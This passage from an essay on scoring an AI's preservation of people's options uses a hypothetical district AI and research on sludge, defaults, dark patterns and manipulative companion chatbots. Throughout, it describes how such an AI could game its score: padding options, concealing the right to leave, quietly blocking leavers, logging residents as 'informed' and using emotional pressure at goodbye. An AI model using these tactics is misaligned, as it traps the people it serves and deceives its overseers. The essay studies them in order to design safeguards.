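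The second row shows a weakness, though. The AI can double the time that every option takes without losing a single combination, because the resident had hours to spare. It can add even more time if it targets only the option it cares about. With the other four at one hour each, it can raise the time for leaving from one hour to six and the count stays at 32. At seven hours the count falls to 31, and at ten to 17. Removing the option altogether would bring it to 16. The count therefore drops almost as far when an option takes all her free time as when it is removed, but most of that drop comes after the option already takes seven hours.

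She has spare hours only because the list omits the rest of her life. If we add an evening class that takes five hours, she begins with 64 combinations. Doubling the time for the other five options now cuts the total to 48, since anyone taking the class has room for only two of them. A fuller list makes the score fall sooner as options take more time, but somebody has to decide what goes on it, and an optimizer can raise the score by adding entries that take no time, since each one doubles the total. If the original five options take four hours each, letting residents pick the colour of their identity cards brings the count back from 16 to 32.

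Counting combinations also doesn't resolve part of the philosophical dispute. An interview that fills the resident with dread may take only half an hour, so it removes few combinations, even if she would give up a month's free time to avoid it. Sen's approach, unlike a count of what fits into her hours, allows for the possibility that she can't face the interview.

### What small costs do to take-up

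Public benefits are a good place to measure these effects, because governments often change what people must do to claim a benefit without changing the entitlement itself. Researchers can then measure take-up, the share of entitled people who use the benefit, or at least the number who claim it. Paperwork is a common requirement, and Sunstein (2018), in *Sludge and Ordeals*, puts the total that the US government imposed in 2015 at 9.78 billion hours, or about 30 hours for every person in the country.

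The US Social Security Administration runs around 1,230 field offices, which help people apply for disability benefits. State examiners, not field office staff, decide whether an applicant is disabled, and they keep using the same rules when an office closes. Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, used 118 closings to study what happens when applying becomes harder but the rules for qualifying do not change. To keep the two groups comparable, they compared areas that had just lost their nearest office with areas that would lose theirs several years later, both before and after the closing.

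Applications fell by 10 per cent and the number of people awarded benefits fell by 16 per cent, and the effect lasted at least two years. The added burden looks small by comparison. Driving to the nearest open office took about 10 minutes longer, the average wait at the counter grew by 4.8 minutes, and processing took 3.4 days longer. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, those 3.4 days would lower the discounted reachability of a benefit by about 3 per cent. Deshpande and Li calculate from the size of the response that people on the margin of applying behaved as if their time were worth $100 an hour.

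They also estimated how much each burden contributed to the fall in applications. Longer driving distance accounted for 4 per cent, congestion at the neighbouring offices, which now had more people to serve, for 54 per cent, and other burdens of switching offices for 42 per cent. A designer who modelled the district as a map with travel times would therefore have missed nearly all of the effect.

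Awards fell by more than applications, so the closings deterred a disproportionate number of people who would have qualified. The share of applications that succeeded fell by about 7 per cent (0.84 ÷ 0.90 = 0.93). The effects were largest for people with moderately severe conditions, little education and low earnings.

More recent studies find effects of a similar size for other benefits, though not for all. Bitler, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *The Intersection of Place and Need*, tracked food assistance in one US state as offices opened and closed. Participation in a neighbourhood fell by 7 to 9 per cent over the two years after a closure, mainly in urban areas. Hicks (2025), in *The Effects of Field Office Closures on Social Assistance Take-Up and Targeting*, found that closures reduced local welfare caseloads by 11.5 per cent but disability caseloads by only 1.6 per cent, which is statistically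 indistinguishable from zero. The contrast with Deshpande and Li may partly reflect what each study measured, since a caseload includes people who were approved years ago. But Hicks also found signs of larger declines among people who knew less about the programmes, so a closure probably affects some people more than others, and an AI could not work out the effect of a new form from average effects.

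Arkansas introduced something closer to the district's 200 steps in June 2018, when it became the first state to attach a work requirement to Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Adults aged 30 to 49 had to work 20 hours a week, take part in approved activities such as job training, or qualify for an exemption, and they had to report this online every month. Anyone who missed three months in a year lost their insurance. *Medicaid Work Requirements In Arkansas* (2020) reports that 18,000 people had lost coverage by April 2019, when a federal judge put the policy on hold.

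For most people subject to Arkansas's Medicaid work requirement, the only new demand was paperwork. AJMC's *Study Finds No Change in Employment After Implementation of Medicaid Work Requirements* quotes Sommers and colleagues, who surveyed residents in the first year and concluded that more than 95 per cent of those targeted already met the requirement or should have been exempt. A third had heard nothing about the policy, according to KFF Health News' *Study: Arkansas Medicaid Work Requirement Hits Those Already Employed*, and the reporting website was unavailable after 9 p.m. MMIT's *Did Arkansas' Medicaid Work Requirements Boost Employment?* reports from the later survey that the share of low-income Arkansans in the targeted age group with Medicaid or subsidised private cover fell from 70.5 per cent in 2016 to 63.7 per cent in 2018, then recovered to 66.1 per cent in 2019. Neither survey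 found that employment had risen.

Officials disputed this reading. In the Los Angeles Times article *Arkansas' Medicaid work requirement left people uninsured without boosting employment* (2019), a spokeswoman for the state's Medicaid programme said that the research was not a robust evaluation and that a proper one would follow people over time. That is a fair criticism of a telephone survey. The federal health secretary, Alex Azar, noted that only 1,452 of the 18,000 had reapplied, and took this as a sign that the others had found jobs with insurance. His argument is weaker, because people who have already failed to get through a reporting system are not likely to return to it quickly. A reapplication rate of 8 per cent is therefore also about what one might expect if the paperwork was the problem. The AI in the district could use the same argument to claim that every resident who stopped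 at step 140 had little desire to leave.

### Friction that protects people

Some friction helps people, and the officials who designed the health review would say theirs does. Sunstein accepts that friction can serve legitimate purposes, such as protecting privacy, collecting information that officials need and steering benefits to those who need them most. Shahab and Lades mention that it can help with problems of self-control and make people stop and think at points in a process. The blogger thezvi, in *Levels of Friction*, calls friction "load bearing" when something valuable depends on it. His example is sports gambling in America, where participation rose sharply once people could bet easily on their phones. He thinks the change was a mistake.

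Economists have a theory that tedious applications might help the poor, because people whose time is worth a lot won't stand in a queue for a benefit, and they tend to need the money least. Deshpande and Li found the opposite for disability benefits, but they report two field experiments that fit the theory better. In Indonesia, when households had to apply in person for a programme that had previously enrolled people automatically, higher-income households disproportionately dropped out. In the United States, help with applying for food assistance brought in people who were healthier on average and entitled to smaller amounts.

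Their own cost-benefit estimates for the office closings also depend on a judgement about who ought to receive benefits, which measuring friction cannot settle. By the government's standard of disability, the closings cost society 5.4 times as much as they saved, but they were a net gain if only the most severely disabled deserve support. Sunstein thinks most defences of sludge are much more attractive in principle than in practice, which is a reason to ask for evidence in each case.

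Cooling-off periods are perhaps the best argument for protective friction, and they come in two kinds. One makes a person wait before she acts. Sunstein cites a 2017 study of this kind by Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, titled *Handgun waiting periods reduce gun deaths*. The other lets her act at once and change her mind afterwards, as a US federal rule does for certain sales made in the buyer's home. A right to cancel adds no friction to the purchase and gives the buyer an extra option. In the district, the equivalent would be to let the resident leave today, with her flat and her doctor kept available for a month. Where a mistake can be undone, this protects her about as well as a waiting period, and it doesn't give the AI a means of keeping her. A waiting period is easier to defend when the act is irreversible, as a shooting is.

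Where a wait is justified, it should have a fixed length and end without anyone's approval. The district's steps meet neither condition, since one review is needed only because an earlier one has expired. It also matters who drops out. If the steps mainly stopped people who were confused or acting on impulse, most of them would say they were relieved when interviewed a year later. If the steps mainly stopped people who had a job waiting and couldn't get a day off for the review, the protection is a pretext, or at best a failure.

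It is safer for the option score to count all friction, including protective friction, and for people outside the system to approve exceptions, as a legislature approves a waiting period for handguns. If the AI lost points only for sludge, the score would depend on the AI's own estimate of what is good for people, and so would no longer limit the AI independently. The people who approve exceptions shouldn't rely only on complaints from residents. Frolov points out that someone filling in a form may not see what it does for others, and quotes the political scientist Herbert Kaufman: "one person's red tape is another's sacred protection". He also insists on asking who is burdened by sludge and who benefits from it. In the district, sludge burdens the resident and lets the AI avoid a loss of 10 points.

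### Which costs, and against whose means

Time and money are the easiest costs to record, but their effect depends on how much a person has. If each of the five options takes four hours a month, a resident with 20 free hours can do all of them and keeps her 32 combinations. With 10 hours she has 16, and with 4 hours she has 6. A single parent with 3 free hours has only 1, which is to do nothing. Companies differ in the same way. Shahab and Lades report that in the European market for emission permits, transaction costs are about €2.02 per tonne for smaller firms and €0.05 for larger ones. An AI scored against the average resident could impose costs on the people with the least to spare and lose very little of its score.

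Effort and distress are harder to measure because nobody can observe them directly. One method is to infer them from what people give up. Deshpande and Li estimate that potential applicants would forgo about $670 in expected benefits to avoid the extra congestion and $510 to avoid the other burdens of switching offices, but only $50 to avoid the longer drive. Such estimates include burdens that measuring time alone would miss, but they need correcting for wealth. A rich person will pay more than a poor one to avoid the same queue, so a score in dollars would treat the rich person's annoyance as the greater harm. Expressing the amount as a share of each person's means removes some of that bias.

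The other method is to ask people how much they mind the steps. Shahab and Lades would favour something like this, because they define sludge by the experience of costs and note that the same form may be far more of a burden for someone with money worries. But an AI scored on people's answers can raise its score by getting them used to the steps, or by persuading them that everyone's life is like this. Self-reports are useful for finding burdens the designers overlooked, but they are weak evidence that 200 steps have stopped being a burden. Atzori (2025), in *Measuring Administrative Friction*, complains that existing sludge audits are vague and hard to put into practice, so designers cannot simply adopt a finished method.

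Risk should count as part of an option's cost, separately from the average cost. Suppose the resident has to give up her flat before the final review, and the review turns down one applicant in ten. The fee and the hours are the same as if she could keep the flat until the decision, but many people would sensibly decide not to apply because they could lose their flat and still be turned down.

Whether a penalty makes someone worse off depends on the starting point. A fine of 100 a month for leaving is clearly a cost. Suppose instead that the AI first gives every resident 100 a month and then stops paying those who leave. Leavers are no worse off than before the allowance began, but they are 100 worse off than last month, and after a few years their rent will have adjusted to the extra income. An AI that counted only fines could therefore use gifts to keep people in the district. Counting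 forfeited benefits as well prevents this, but makes the AI a little more reluctant to give people anything. thezvi's advice to look at relative as well as absolute friction applies here, since staying can become so effortless that two steps feel like a lot.

Obstacles the AI did not create leave the resident just as stuck as those it did. A penalty for making things worse seems to need only the obstacles the AI added, and it would be unfair to penalize the AI when a flood washes out the road, but responsibility is hard to trace. When a Social Security office closed, more than half of the fall in applications came from congestion at other offices, where nobody had changed anything. Shahab and Lades note that paperwork requirements can also accumulate over the years without anyone intending it, partly because the experts who run a system no longer notice what newcomers struggle with. If the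 baseline is what would happen if the AI did nothing, an AI that runs every office in the district can let queues lengthen and certificates expire, and the comparison will show no loss.

So the score should include every expense and difficulty the resident faces, whatever its source. The AI's operators can then decide separately how much of a change to hold the AI responsible for, usually by comparing current conditions with those on a fixed date and making allowance for events such as floods. This holds the AI responsible for some deterioration that it only failed to prevent, which is reasonable if it runs the clinics, the transport and the records, but much less so if it only answers the telephone in one of the offices.

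## Keeping people from knowing about an option

Suppose the district keeps January's rules. Leaving takes two steps, costs nothing and carries no penalty, so there is almost no friction to measure. But the AI has stopped mentioning that residents may leave. A woman who arrived as a child and has never met anyone who left will stay as reliably as if leaving took 200 steps. The AI does not have to change her aims. She may want a better doctor or a job by the sea as much as before, and she would go if she knew she could.

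### Four kinds of ignorance

There are at least four things she may not know about leaving:

- Existence: she has no idea that residents may leave.
- Method: she knows they may, but not which office takes the notice or what the form is called.
- Reliability: she knows how to apply, but not whether the guard will honour her permit.
- Consequences: she is sure she could get out, but not whether she would keep her place in the queue for surgery or be let back in.

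People who don't know how to use an option usually realise it and ask, so a confusing form soon produces a line at the help desk, but people who don't know that an option exists won't ask or complain. Doubts about an option's reliability and consequences act more like a deterrent, because the resident can still apply but has to weigh the chance of giving up her flat for nothing. An AI can increase those doubts without lying, by leaving a rumour about refusals uncorrected or by reporting every accident on the road out and none of the safe arrivals, much as a warning screen can put people off a product with true statements.

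Reliability is hard to judge from outside because it depends on what other people would do. Kramer (2003) argues that nobody can know whether a person was free to do something without knowing how others would have acted if she had tried. An AI could exploit this by turning back everyone who sets out and leaving the gate open the rest of the time. If 2 per cent of residents set out in a given month, none of them get through, but the gate is open for the other 98 per cent, who have no reason to doubt it. Cote (2021) points out in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value* that whether something will prevent a person from acting may depend on whether she intends to act. An average over all residents would therefore put the reliability of leaving at 98 per cent, even though it is zero for anyone who wants to leave.

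### The safe

Not knowing the method is the easiest of the four to quantify. If the resident's exit permit is in a safe with a three-digit lock and she doesn't know the code, her first try has a 1 in 1,000 chance of opening it.

Reachability still gives the open safe a value of 1, because one of her policies is to type 472, which always opens it. Computing the score over her policies instead of the AI's doesn't solve the problem, since she is physically able to press the right buttons.

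The mistake is in the order of two operations. Let every code be equally likely, and compare

average over codes of [max over policies of the chance of opening] = 1

max over policies of [average over codes of the chance of opening] = 1/1,000

In the first line, the policy can differ for each code, as if she had been told the code before she began. In the second, she has to choose a policy without knowing the code. An AI that knows the code and uses it in its model computes the first line, but a designer who wants the score to reflect her ignorance needs the second.

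Empowerment has the same problem. Suppose she gets one try and observes only whether the safe opens. If the code in the model is fixed at 472, her choice of digits determines which of the two results she sees, so her empowerment is 1 bit. If the model averages over all the codes she considers possible, every choice of digits has the same 1 in 1,000 chance of opening the safe, so the result gives no information about what she typed and her empowerment is 0 bits.

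The missing code matters less the more tries she gets. If the safe locks permanently after three wrong codes, her chance of opening it is 3 in 1,000. If it never locks and each try takes ten seconds, she can try all 1,000 codes in under three hours, so not knowing the code only delays her. With seven digits, the same method could take about three years. A score that counts friction properly will therefore reflect some ignorance of method, provided it includes the time a person needs to find out. It won't reflect ignorance of existence, because a person who has never heard of the safe won't try to open it.

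### A strategy that exists and a strategy she knows

Logicians who study strategic ability ran into the same problem. Their formulas express claims such as "this agent has a strategy that brings about that result", and such a claim can be true of an agent who has no idea what the strategy is. Jamroga and van der Hoek took up the difficulty in *Agents that Know How to Play* (2004). For the safe, three claims need separating:

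1. Some strategy opens it.
2. She knows that some strategy opens it.
3. There is some strategy of which she knows that it opens the safe.

If she doesn't have the code, the first two statements are true and the third is false. The second and third contain the same words in a different order, but the second means she knows that a code exists, while the third means she knows the code itself, which she needs in order to act.

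A strategy should count only if it meets two conditions. It must have her do the same thing in any two situations she can't tell apart, which rules out strategies that use information she lacks. It must also succeed in every situation that, for all she knows, she might be in. The first condition alone is too weak because "Type 472" prescribes the same digits whatever the code is, and it works if the code happens to be 472. "Try every code in turn" meets both conditions if the safe never locks, but no strategy does if she has only one try.

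The strict test is too harsh for an option score. Someone with one try left to guess a code fails it whether she has narrowed the code to two candidates or still has 1,000. The chance of success under her best plan, given what she knows, distinguishes the two cases, because it is 1/2 in the first and 1/1,000 in the second.

*Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies* (Belardinelli, 2014) cites this work along with a successor by Jamroga and Thomas Ågotnes, *Constructive knowledge* (2007), on what agents can achieve under imperfect information. *An Epistemic Strategy Logic* (Huang and van der Meyden, 2014) is useful for the question of whether the guard will honour a permit. In this logic, each state of the system includes every agent's current strategy, so a formula can express what one agent would know if she knew the others' strategies. The resident's doubt about the guard is a doubt about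 the AI's strategy. If knowing that strategy would be enough for her to know that her permit will work, publishing the AI's rules for departures would settle her doubt. If the rules leave room for discretion or chance, she needs a record of what happened to earlier applicants.

### Unfree, or unaware of a freedom?

Philosophers disagree about whether someone without the code lacks a freedom or has one she doesn't know about. According to Garnett (2022), Steiner, Carter and Kramer hold that how free a person is depends on the range of bodily movements she is not physically prevented from making. Kramer's F Postulate is that a person is free to do something if and only if she is unprevented from doing it. By that standard, the resident is free to enter the code, because nobody prevents her from pressing 4, 7 and 2.

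Garnett (2007), in *Ignorance, Incompetence and the Concept of Liberty*, argues against this position using a harder lock. A prisoner's cell door opens with a seven-digit combination, and he is at liberty to enter any digits. Carter treats the liberty to enter the right digits and the liberty to open the lock as one liberty under two descriptions. Carter must therefore conclude either that the prisoner is free to open the door, in which case the captors have failed to lock him up, or that he is not free to press those seven keys, although nothing stops him. Garnett finds neither conclusion appealing and argues that these are two separate liberties. He supports this with the example of a footballer who has an open goal in the last minute of a match that his side is losing 4–0. The player is at liberty to score but not to win, so the two liberties can't be the same.

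Garnett instead uses a simple account, on which a person is at liberty to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. Someone who tries to open the safe without the code will almost certainly fail, so she is not at liberty to open it, regardless of who or what kept the code from her.

The two camps divide over that last clause. Garnett notes that most recent defenders of the negative view, including Carter, accept that ignorance can reduce freedom if it is attributable in the right way to other people. In *Bivalent Social Freedom* (2023), a dissertation that Carter co-supervised, Huseynli lists ignorance among the mental obstacles to action. He likewise holds that a person is unfree when others cause her inability, but merely unable when she or nature causes it. In his example, it matters morally whether workers or a landslide blocked a driver's road.

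Under this rule, an AI that deletes the page about departures makes residents unfree to leave, or at least less free. The rule is harder to apply to an AI that never wrote the page, because somebody has to decide whether silence causes ignorance, and an AI with a reason to stay silent will argue that it doesn't. Garnett's answer is safer for a score. The score would record what a resident would fail to do because she didn't know about it, and the question of fault would be settled separately, as with costs.

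Any list of options needs a rule for when to stop dividing "leave" into narrower entries, and Garnett thinks ignorance and clumsiness supply one. Nobody can move an arm along a path specified down to the last particle, or deliberately score a goal at the exact moment an asteroid hits Alpha Centauri, so nobody has the liberty to do either. He proposes counting the most specific actions that a person could carry out if she tried. This makes the number finite, but it also lets an optimizer raise the number by teaching trivia, since every bus timetable the resident learns adds precise journeys she can make on purpose. An AI could raise her count by teaching her every timetable except that of the one bus that crosses the district line. Garnett's count doesn't guard against this because he deliberately sets aside how to weight options.

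Cote treats the freedom to leave the cell as a matter of degree. He describes getting out as "available to you, but not very accessible", and measures accessibility by the chance that a person succeeds if she intends to. If she learns that the first digit of the safe's code is 4, her chance of opening it on one try rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, so she gains some freedom even though she still can't count on opening it.

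The woman who has never heard that residents may leave has no occasion to try, and neither test accounts for this. If she did try, she would very probably succeed, because leaving takes only two steps. So she is at liberty to go on Garnett's account, and the option is highly accessible on Cote's.

### Whether the option comes to mind

Economists call the options that a person actually thinks about her consideration set. Manzini and Mariotti, in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets* (2014), model a person who has a fixed order of preference but doesn't notice everything. Each option comes to mind with its own probability, independently of the others, and she picks the best of those that do. Write c(a) for the probability that option a comes to mind. She chooses a if she thinks of it and fails to think of anything she likes better:

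P(a) = c(a) × product of (1 − c(b)) over every option b that she prefers to a

If nothing comes to mind, she does nothing.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a resident who is unhappy with her clinic can leave, change doctors or appeal. Throughout the example, she thinks of changing doctors with probability 0.8 and of appealing with probability 0.5.

| Her situation | Leaves | Changes doctor | Appeals | Does nothing |
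|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes leaving best, c(leave) = 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Likes leaving best, c(leave) = 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Likes leaving least, c(leave) = 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

In the second row, the AI has stopped mentioning departures. The resident's preferences are the same as in the first row and all three options are still on the list, but her chance of leaving has fallen from 90 per cent to 10. The third row describes a resident who knows she could leave but would rather not. She is about as unlikely to leave as the uninformed resident, so low take-up alone can't show whether people dislike an option or haven't heard of it.

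The model offers a way to tell an uninformed resident from one who likes leaving least. If leaving were removed from the list of options, the uninformed resident's chance of changing doctor would rise from 0.72 to 0.80, because she would no longer sometimes think of leaving and prefer it. The ratio 0.72/0.80 equals 1 − c(leave), which gives c(leave) = 0.1. For the woman who likes leaving least, the chances of choosing the other options would stay the same, since she would choose leaving only if she had thought of neither alternative. The method needs data from people with different lists of options, but removing an option to learn whether anyone knew about it would defeat the purpose. Comparing districts or years in which the options already differ is more acceptable, though less conclusive.

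A designer who doesn't want the AI to guess at preferences can use c directly. For any option, c is the probability that the resident would choose it if it were the one she liked best. The sum of the c values is the number of options she is expected to think of, which is 2.2 in the first row and 1.4 in the second, while the plain count stays at 3. The assumption that she thinks of each option independently is weak, because a person who asks one official a question hears about several options or none.

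A person can think of an option and still not manage to use it. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo separated these two steps in a randomized trial, reported in *Take-Up and Targeting* (2019), of older people in Pennsylvania who probably qualified for food assistance but were not enrolled. They left one group alone, told a second group that they were likely to be eligible, and told a third group the same thing while also offering help with applying. Information alone raised enrolment, and information with help raised it further. The difference between the first two groups is the effect of telling people, and the difference between the second and third is the effect of offering help once they have been told.

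For the district, the result suggests that an AI could fail in two separate ways and use success at one to hide failure at the other. It could publicise the right to leave but make the form impossible to complete, or simplify the form but tell nobody. The trial doesn't show which kind of ignorance the message corrected. Many of those people had presumably heard of food assistance but didn't realise they qualified, which is closer to doubting that an option is reliable than to not knowing it exists. A message from outside may also work simply as a reminder.

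### When the AI is the one she asks

In most towns, if officials don't tell a resident about departures, she might still hear about them from a neighbour or a newspaper. Suppose a neighbour would mention leaving with probability 0.3, a newspaper with probability 0.3 and the AI with probability 0.5, all independently. The chance that she hears from at least one is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 0.76. If the AI doesn't mention it, the chance falls to 0.51. If the AI is her only source, the same omission lowers the chance from 0.5 to 0, so it does far more damage once people have stopped asking anyone else.

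An AI can also keep residents in by not telling them that they can leave, which doesn't lower the discounted reachability of leaving. Adding 198 steps did lower it, so a heavy enough penalty could deter the AI from doing that. A rule that only forbids the AI from making residents worse off than they would be without it (non-obstruction) wouldn't help either if they wouldn't have heard about the option without the AI.

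A second problem with relying on the AI is that it supplies the evidence for its own score. To estimate c(leave), it needs to know what residents have heard, and its main source may be its own records of what it told them. If it put a line about departures on the ninth screen of an answer, it could record everyone who opened the answer as "informed". If it writes a separate reply for each person, neighbours can't easily discover that they received different lists. A resident's own questions don't protect her either, unless she asks what else she could do. If she asks "How do I change my doctor?", a complete and truthful reply need not mention leaving.

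Every useful answer leaves things out, so a pattern of omissions is stronger evidence of concealment than a single one. Outsiders could draw up a full list of remedies for a bad clinic, put the same question to the AI many times in different words, and record whether each remedy appears, how far down it comes, and how it is described. They could then repeat the exercise with a copy of the AI whose score doesn't fall when people leave. If that copy mentions leaving in 40 answers out of 100 and the district's AI mentions it in 5, brevity doesn't explain the difference. Position and description matter because an AI that learns to mention leaving every time can still put it last and call it "relocation outside the protected area".

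### What she would have to know

An AI can reasonably be scored on whether a resident could find an option when she had a use for it, but not on whether she knows all her options, because nobody does. With only 20 things she might do or not do this year, she has more than a million combinations, and if an AI explained them all, she would have trouble finding the five she cares about. Even a short list of important options would be out of date by the time she had memorised it.

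A test of whether people can find out that an option exists would start from an aim rather than the option's name. It would give people like her a problem, such as a clinic that can't treat their condition, and measure how many discover within an hour that they could leave. They should be free to ask neighbours and independent advisers as well as the AI, and the score should include the hour as friction. A notice that appears only when someone types its exact title would fail.

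For method, she needs only one plan that works and that she can identify from what she knows or can look up. In Garnett's example, a person who can take either of two buses to the park is still at liberty to go if someone bans him from one of them. By the same reasoning, a resident who knows one good way out doesn't need to know the rest. The score would take the maximum only over plans she could pick without knowing the code, as in the second formula for the safe.

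Assessing reliability requires comparing what people expect with what happens. If 95 per cent of complete applications succeed but residents believe that only half do, the option is less open than the record suggests. If residents overestimate the success rate, some will give up their flats for applications that fail. Publishing the outcomes of past applications helps correct both errors, provided someone other than the AI keeps the count. A similar comparison is needed for the consequences of moving, but only for large ones, such as losing a place in the surgery queue. Nobody can foresee everything that follows from moving house, and requiring complete foresight would give the AI a reason to delay every departure until it had finished its forecast.

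Carter would probably object to testing residents. In the interview with Carter and Costella, he defends opacity respect, the view that once citizens' capacities meet a minimum, a state that treats them as equals takes those capacities as given and refuses to assess their level. An AI that quizzed each resident on her rights and graded her freedom by the answers would come close to what he finds disrespectful. It is doubtful whether knowing the name of a form is one of the capacities he means, and the designers can mostly avoid the issue by testing the information instead of the resident. They can ask volunteers to try to find the way out using what is publicly available.

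The harder decision is which options deserve this effort. If the AI chooses, it will choose options that don't lower its score when people use them. If it has to make every option equally easy to find, important options such as leaving will compete for attention with trivial ones such as the colour of an identity card. Garnett observes that freedoms such as freedom of assembly require a sufficient amount, not the greatest possible amount, and the same is probably true of knowledge. People outside the system would list a modest number of options that every resident must be able to discover, including leaving, refusing and appealing, and residents would be left to find the rest themselves. Some residents will then miss an option that would have suited them because it wasn't on the list.

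## Presentation and the ability to choose

A resident may want to live elsewhere, know that she is allowed to leave, know which form to send and need only two free steps to go. She can still be in the district a year later. The AI may have presented the choice so that staying is the default and leaving feels rude or reckless, or she may be unable to bring herself to start. In either case she still wants to leave, so she has lost something that she would not have lost if she had come to prefer the district.

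### How presentation works

Suppose the default, which applies if a resident does nothing, is that her registration renews every January. A resident who wants to leave must send in an exit form, but she keeps putting it off and has a 1 per cent chance of sending it on any given day. If she can send it at any time, she has a 97 per cent chance of doing so within a year (1 − 0.99³⁶⁵). If the AI accepts exit forms only during a 30-day window each year, the chance falls to 26 per cent. On the day the window opens, this restriction doesn't lower a score based on her best plan, because that plan is to send the form that morning.

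A default can also work as advice. A resident who sees that her registration renews automatically may conclude that the people who run the district think most residents should stay.

People often read down a list only until they reach something acceptable, so the order of options affects what they choose. If three in ten of the remaining readers stop after each entry, only 24 per cent reach the fifth. A resident who complains about her clinic may know that she could leave, but if "change doctor" is at the top of the page, she will probably try that first. Wording can also make the same act more or less attractive, as when a button is labelled "give up my protection" instead of "leave the district".

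Pressure at the moment of refusal works differently because it comes after a user has decided. For example, she presses "leave", and the AI asks whether she has thought about her children. The question takes five seconds, so it adds almost no friction to leaving, and it gives her no new information.

### Pension defaults

The best-known evidence on defaults comes from 401(k) plans, the retirement savings accounts that American employers offer. Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large health-care and insurance company that changed its enrolment rules on 1 April 1998. Before then, employees had to fill in a form or telephone to join the plan. Afterwards, the company enrolled new employees automatically and put 3 per cent of their pay into a money market fund, but they could change the rate or the fund, or opt out, at any time.

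Automatic enrolment more than doubled participation among new employees, according to Chicago Booth's *Savings in America*. A substantial fraction of participants also kept both the default 3 per cent contribution rate and the default money market fund, a combination that very few employees had picked when they had to choose. After a year's service, the company added 50 cents to each dollar an employee saved, on savings of up to 6 per cent of pay, so someone who stayed at 3 per cent received 1.5 per cent of pay from the company instead of 3. People hired shortly before and shortly after the change were fairly similar, so different aims are unlikely to explain their different choices. Madrian and Shea attribute the behaviour partly to inertia and partly to employees who took the default as investment advice from the company.

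The effect of a default can last for years. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2001) found in *For Better or for Worse* that half of automatically enrolled participants still had the default contribution rate and fund after three years. In their sample, the gain from having more savers roughly offset the loss from the low default rate and cautious fund on average, although people who would otherwise have saved nothing did better.

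Later work suggests the long-run effect on savings is much smaller than it first seemed. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after nine firms introduced automatic savings policies with 55,937 hired in the year before. The firms introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in the savings rate, or both. On average, the policies raised long-run saving by 0.6 per cent of income. Extrapolating from employees' first year, as one would from the early studies, gives 2.6 per cent.

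Part of that gap is unrelated to how people choose. Employees changed jobs, lost company contributions they had not served long enough to keep, and cashed out 42 per cent of their balances on leaving. But people also overcame the defaults. Those who had to enrol themselves gradually caught up, and in 21 plans only 43 per cent of employees let their first automatic increase take effect. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their main estimate rests on a small sample of nine firms, but they cite results in the same direction from larger samples.

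This is roughly what we would expect from the exit form example. A default influences people most at first and loses some of its influence if the alternative stays available and easy to choose. It may therefore do little lasting damage when the alternative never expires. But when an appeal has a 30-day deadline, only the early effect matters, and pension research finds that the early effect is large.

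Designers can stop the AI from choosing the defaults itself, and they can avoid putting short deadlines on any option that a default works against. They can't forbid defaults altogether, since something has to happen when a resident doesn't reply. Regulators have the same difficulty with cookie banners and browser choice screens.

### Interfaces built to get a yes

A dark pattern is an interface design that steers people into choices they would not otherwise make, usually to benefit whoever built it. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) tested such designs by offering large samples of Americans a data protection plan of doubtful value. When participants could simply accept or decline, about 11 per cent accepted. A mild set of dark patterns, including a first screen that offered "other options" instead of a way to decline, raised this to about 26 per cent.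 An aggressive set, which added screens that people had to wait through and a confusing final question, raised it to about 42 per cent.

The researchers assigned people to the versions at random, so the groups should have wanted the plan equally at the start, and the difference in refusals gives an estimate of the design's effect. With the plain screen, 89 people in 100 refused, compared with 58 in 100 with the aggressive version. If the aggressive design didn't cause anyone to refuse, it led about a third of the people who would have refused (31 out of 89) to accept. In the district, an AI could likewise reduce how many people choose "decline monitoring" without removing the button.

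The plan's price hardly affected acceptance once dark patterns were in use. People's annoyance wasn't a reliable warning either. The aggressive version caused a strong backlash, but the mild one did not, even though it more than doubled acceptance. People with less education were more susceptible to the mild version. In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz compared individual techniques. Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked particularly well, while messages urging people to act immediately did not increase acceptance. So an outsider can't tell how much a screen interferes with a choice from how pushy it looks.

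### Saying goodbye to a companion

Unlike a web page, which shows everyone much the same words, a chatbot can respond personally when someone refuses. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how companion apps, which offer friendship, romance or emotional support, respond when users say goodbye. They held 200 short conversations on each of six apps, with a language model writing the user's side, and ended each one with a goodbye. On five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of the replies used guilt, neediness, curiosity or another emotional tactic to keep the user there. The rates ranged from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, never used such tactics. It is a wellness service run by a public benefit corporation and, unlike the others, had no paid extras at the time, so companion chatbots probably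 do not have to behave this way.

The researchers then tested the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 participants talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and received either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies. A button for ending the conversation was in plain view. In a second experiment, 1,137 participants read an exchange like this and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table combines results from both experiments.

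| Reply to the goodbye | Average seconds stayed | Average messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user by the arm (in words) | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complaint that the user has not answered | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving so soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
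| Plea that the chatbot exists only for the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

Hinting at something left unsaid kept people longest and made them no more inclined to quit the app than a neutral farewell did. An optimizer that learned from both results would hint instead of pleading.

The participants' aims don't seem to have changed. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people replied after a manipulative farewell, and in 75 per cent of them the person repeated that they were leaving. Many were being polite. Curiosity and anger explained why people stayed, but enjoyment did not. A long relationship wasn't necessary either, since the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

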